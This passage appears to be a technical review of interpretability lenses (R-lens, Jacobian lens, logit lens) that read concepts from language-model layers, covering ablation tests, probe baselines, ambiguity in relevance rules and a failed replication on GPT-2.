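- In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at the word "sushi" in layer 2 with the R-lens and layer 14 with the Jacobian lens.
- At "Jordan" in "The athlete Michael Jordan", "basketball" appeared in layer 4 instead of layer 20.
- At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th.

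The developers then tested whether the models use these directions. For each of 30 two-step questions, they sampled eight answers before and eight after removing the intermediate word's lens direction from the activation at the second-to-last token. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy more than removing the Jacobian-lens or logit-lens direction. The two smaller mixture-of-experts models were exceptions when the developers edited only the first half of the layers.

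This is good evidence that the early directions matter, though the drop could also be larger because removing the R-lens direction removes more of the activation. Removing the R-lens directions of unrelated words would show how much of the drop is specific to the concept.

The developers also trained linear probes to tell apart ten items in a category, such as ten famous athletes, and recorded the earliest layer at which the probes were at least 99 per cent accurate. They treat this layer as a rough limit on how early any lens could read the concept. The R-lens came much closer to the limit than the Jacobian lens did, and it read landmarks earlier than the probes did, so the limit isn't strict. The limit may also be too early, because a probe can separate Michael Jordan from nine other athletes by name alone, even if the activation contains nothing about basketball.

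The developers conclude that early layers contain concepts that a lens can read. That seems right for facts attached to a particular word. A model needs little context to connect sushi with Japan or Verona with Italy, so it could look up these facts within a few layers. This fits with Hernandez and colleagues' finding that such facts can be read from GPT-J's early layers.

The examples are much weaker evidence about concepts that the model must assemble from a whole passage, such as the recognition that a scenario is a test. Both explanations could therefore be partly right. The ordinary lens misses word-level facts already present in early layers, but more abstract concepts may not form until a third of the way through the network.

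### How far the R-lens results go

The R-lens does not improve on the Jacobian lens for every task. When Braun and colleagues used it to detect uncertainty, it performed much like the Jacobian lens across depth and was no better in the early layers.

The small number of texts may also favour the R-lens. If texts are independent, an average over 25 has a sampling error about six times as large as an average over 1,000. Texts with unusually large Jacobians also affect the average more in a small sample. Rules that limit these Jacobians would help most when there are few texts, and the ordinary lens might match the R-lens if given more texts. Ten texts were enough for a good lens in Sonnet 4.5, but a concept counted as found in that test if it appeared at any layer, so the test could have missed errors confined to the early layers.

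The result for the biggest model needs particular caution. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the R-lenses for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B use extra rules chosen because they gave the best readouts. One of these rules multiplies the gradient through an always-active MLP by four. The Jacobian lenses had no such tuning. If the developers chose the rules on the same prompts they used for the comparison, the R-lenses' reported advantage is too large. The R-lens for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B uses only the three basic rules, so that comparison is fairer.

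Depth alone does not explain which models benefit most. The developers were motivated by the way errors build up as the backward pass crosses more layers. If that were the main problem, the two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, which have 64 layers, should benefit more than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43.

A more basic objection is that relevance rules depend on how a function is written. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product x₁x₂x₃ at the values 2, 3 and 4. The output is 24, and the rule splits relevance equally at each multiplication.

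| Order of multiplication | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Both rows have the same function and gradient, and setting any one input to zero removes the full 24. Only the relevance scores differ. You et al. confirmed the effect in a small attention network without a softmax, trained on handwritten digits.

The half-rule also splits credit equally. A gated MLP with SiLU multiplies the gate's input, its sigmoid and the other branch. The R-lens holds the sigmoid constant and divides the credit between the other two factors, but a different choice would give a different lens for the same model. The Jacobian lens avoids this ambiguity because a derivative depends only on the function. The rules therefore need to be validated with interventions.

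The collapse that Sixt and colleagues found in other modified backward passes is less likely here, because the R-lens keeps the signs of the model's weights and RelP's correlations are high in most models. Sixt and colleagues' random-vector test could check this.

### Better conditioned or less variable?

The R-lens could improve readouts by making each text's matrix stretch directions more evenly, or by making the matrices of different texts more alike, so that less cancels in the average. Gong and colleagues write the R-lens as an average of products with one factor per layer, so its singular values can still spread and its terms can still cancel, as in the Jacobian lens.

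The half-rule should improve conditioning, because it halves each gated MLP's Jacobian relative to the skip connection. In the L/ℓ model of a 40-layer network, suppose attention and the MLPs contribute equally to each layer's squared branch strength. Halving the MLPs' Jacobians then lowers the layer-4-to-output condition number from about 180 to about 50. Trained networks are far more uneven than this model, so these numbers indicate only the likely direction of the effect.

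The other two rules should mainly reduce variation. The true derivative of normalisation removes one direction out of thousands, which hardly affects the overall spread, but the direction differs for each input. The true slope of SiLU ranges from about −0.1 to 1.1. The rule's slope has a similar range, 0 to 1, but never changes sign, so fewer terms should cancel.

In the developers' measurements of Qwen3.6-27B, the layers formed two or three bands with similar angles between words' R-lens vectors, compared with four or five bands for the Jacobian lens. The two lenses differed most in the early layers. Either better conditioning or lower variation could produce these differences.

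The published files contain both lenses for all eight models, so anyone can calculate the singular values of the averaged matrices. Measuring how the matrices vary between texts would require refitting the lenses and keeping each text's matrix. Fitting a lens with one rule at a time would be even more informative. If the half-rule alone produced most of the gain, conditioning would be the more likely explanation.

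### A failed replication on GPT-2

In GPT-2, the averaged gradient clearly misses information that is present. An independent replication fitted Jacobian lenses to GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 Medium (355 million). It compared them with the logit lens on 60 new prompts, using the median rank each lens gave to the model's own next word. In GPT-2 Small, the logit lens ranked this word higher at all 11 layers tested, with median ranks between 1 and 43, while the Jacobian lens's median ranks in early layers were in the thousands. In GPT-2 Medium, the logit lens ranked it higher at 22 of 23 layers, and the two lenses almost tied at the remaining layer.

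A programming error is unlikely. With the Jacobian set to the identity, the code reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives matched the measured effects of small changes to the network to within one part in a million. Using 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference to the results.

Leaving out the first 16 positions of each text improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408. The logit lens still did better everywhere. In Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, leaving out early tokens hardly mattered.

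Massive activations probably explain much of this. When the replicator kept only the largest 1 per cent of the averaged Jacobian's entries, the lens appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers. But its top word across all 60 prompts was always one of nine fillers, such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries came from two coordinates in which GPT-2 is known to have extreme values. If two coordinates dominate the matrix, thousands of words get nearly the same lens vectors, as one would expect from a badly conditioned Jacobian.

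Both lenses also look more accurate than they are because the final normalisation adds a constant that favours frequent words. Without that constant, the median rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 words, so random guessing would give a median rank of about 25,000. The Jacobian lens did worse than that, which suggests a systematic distortion, because pure noise would do no worse than guessing.

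Next-word prediction is a poor test of the Jacobian lens, which ranked last on that task even in Sonnet 4.5. The replication also tested the words one to five positions further on, which should suit the Jacobian lens better. In GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens still gave those words thousands of times less probability than the logit lens did. The gap was smaller in GPT-2 Medium, but it grew over the first few positions.

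GPT-2 is unusually well suited to the logit lens, as Belrose and colleagues also noted. In GPT-Neo, another family of small models, the logit lens works badly on most layers. Results from two small GPT-2 models from 2019 are therefore weak evidence about how the Jacobian lens performs in current models. Its successful swaps in Gemma-3-4B-it show that the Jacobian lens doesn't need a huge model to work.

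An R-lens for GPT-2 would be a useful next test, because RelP's biggest improvements over the gradient came in that model family and the logit lens has already shown that the information is present.
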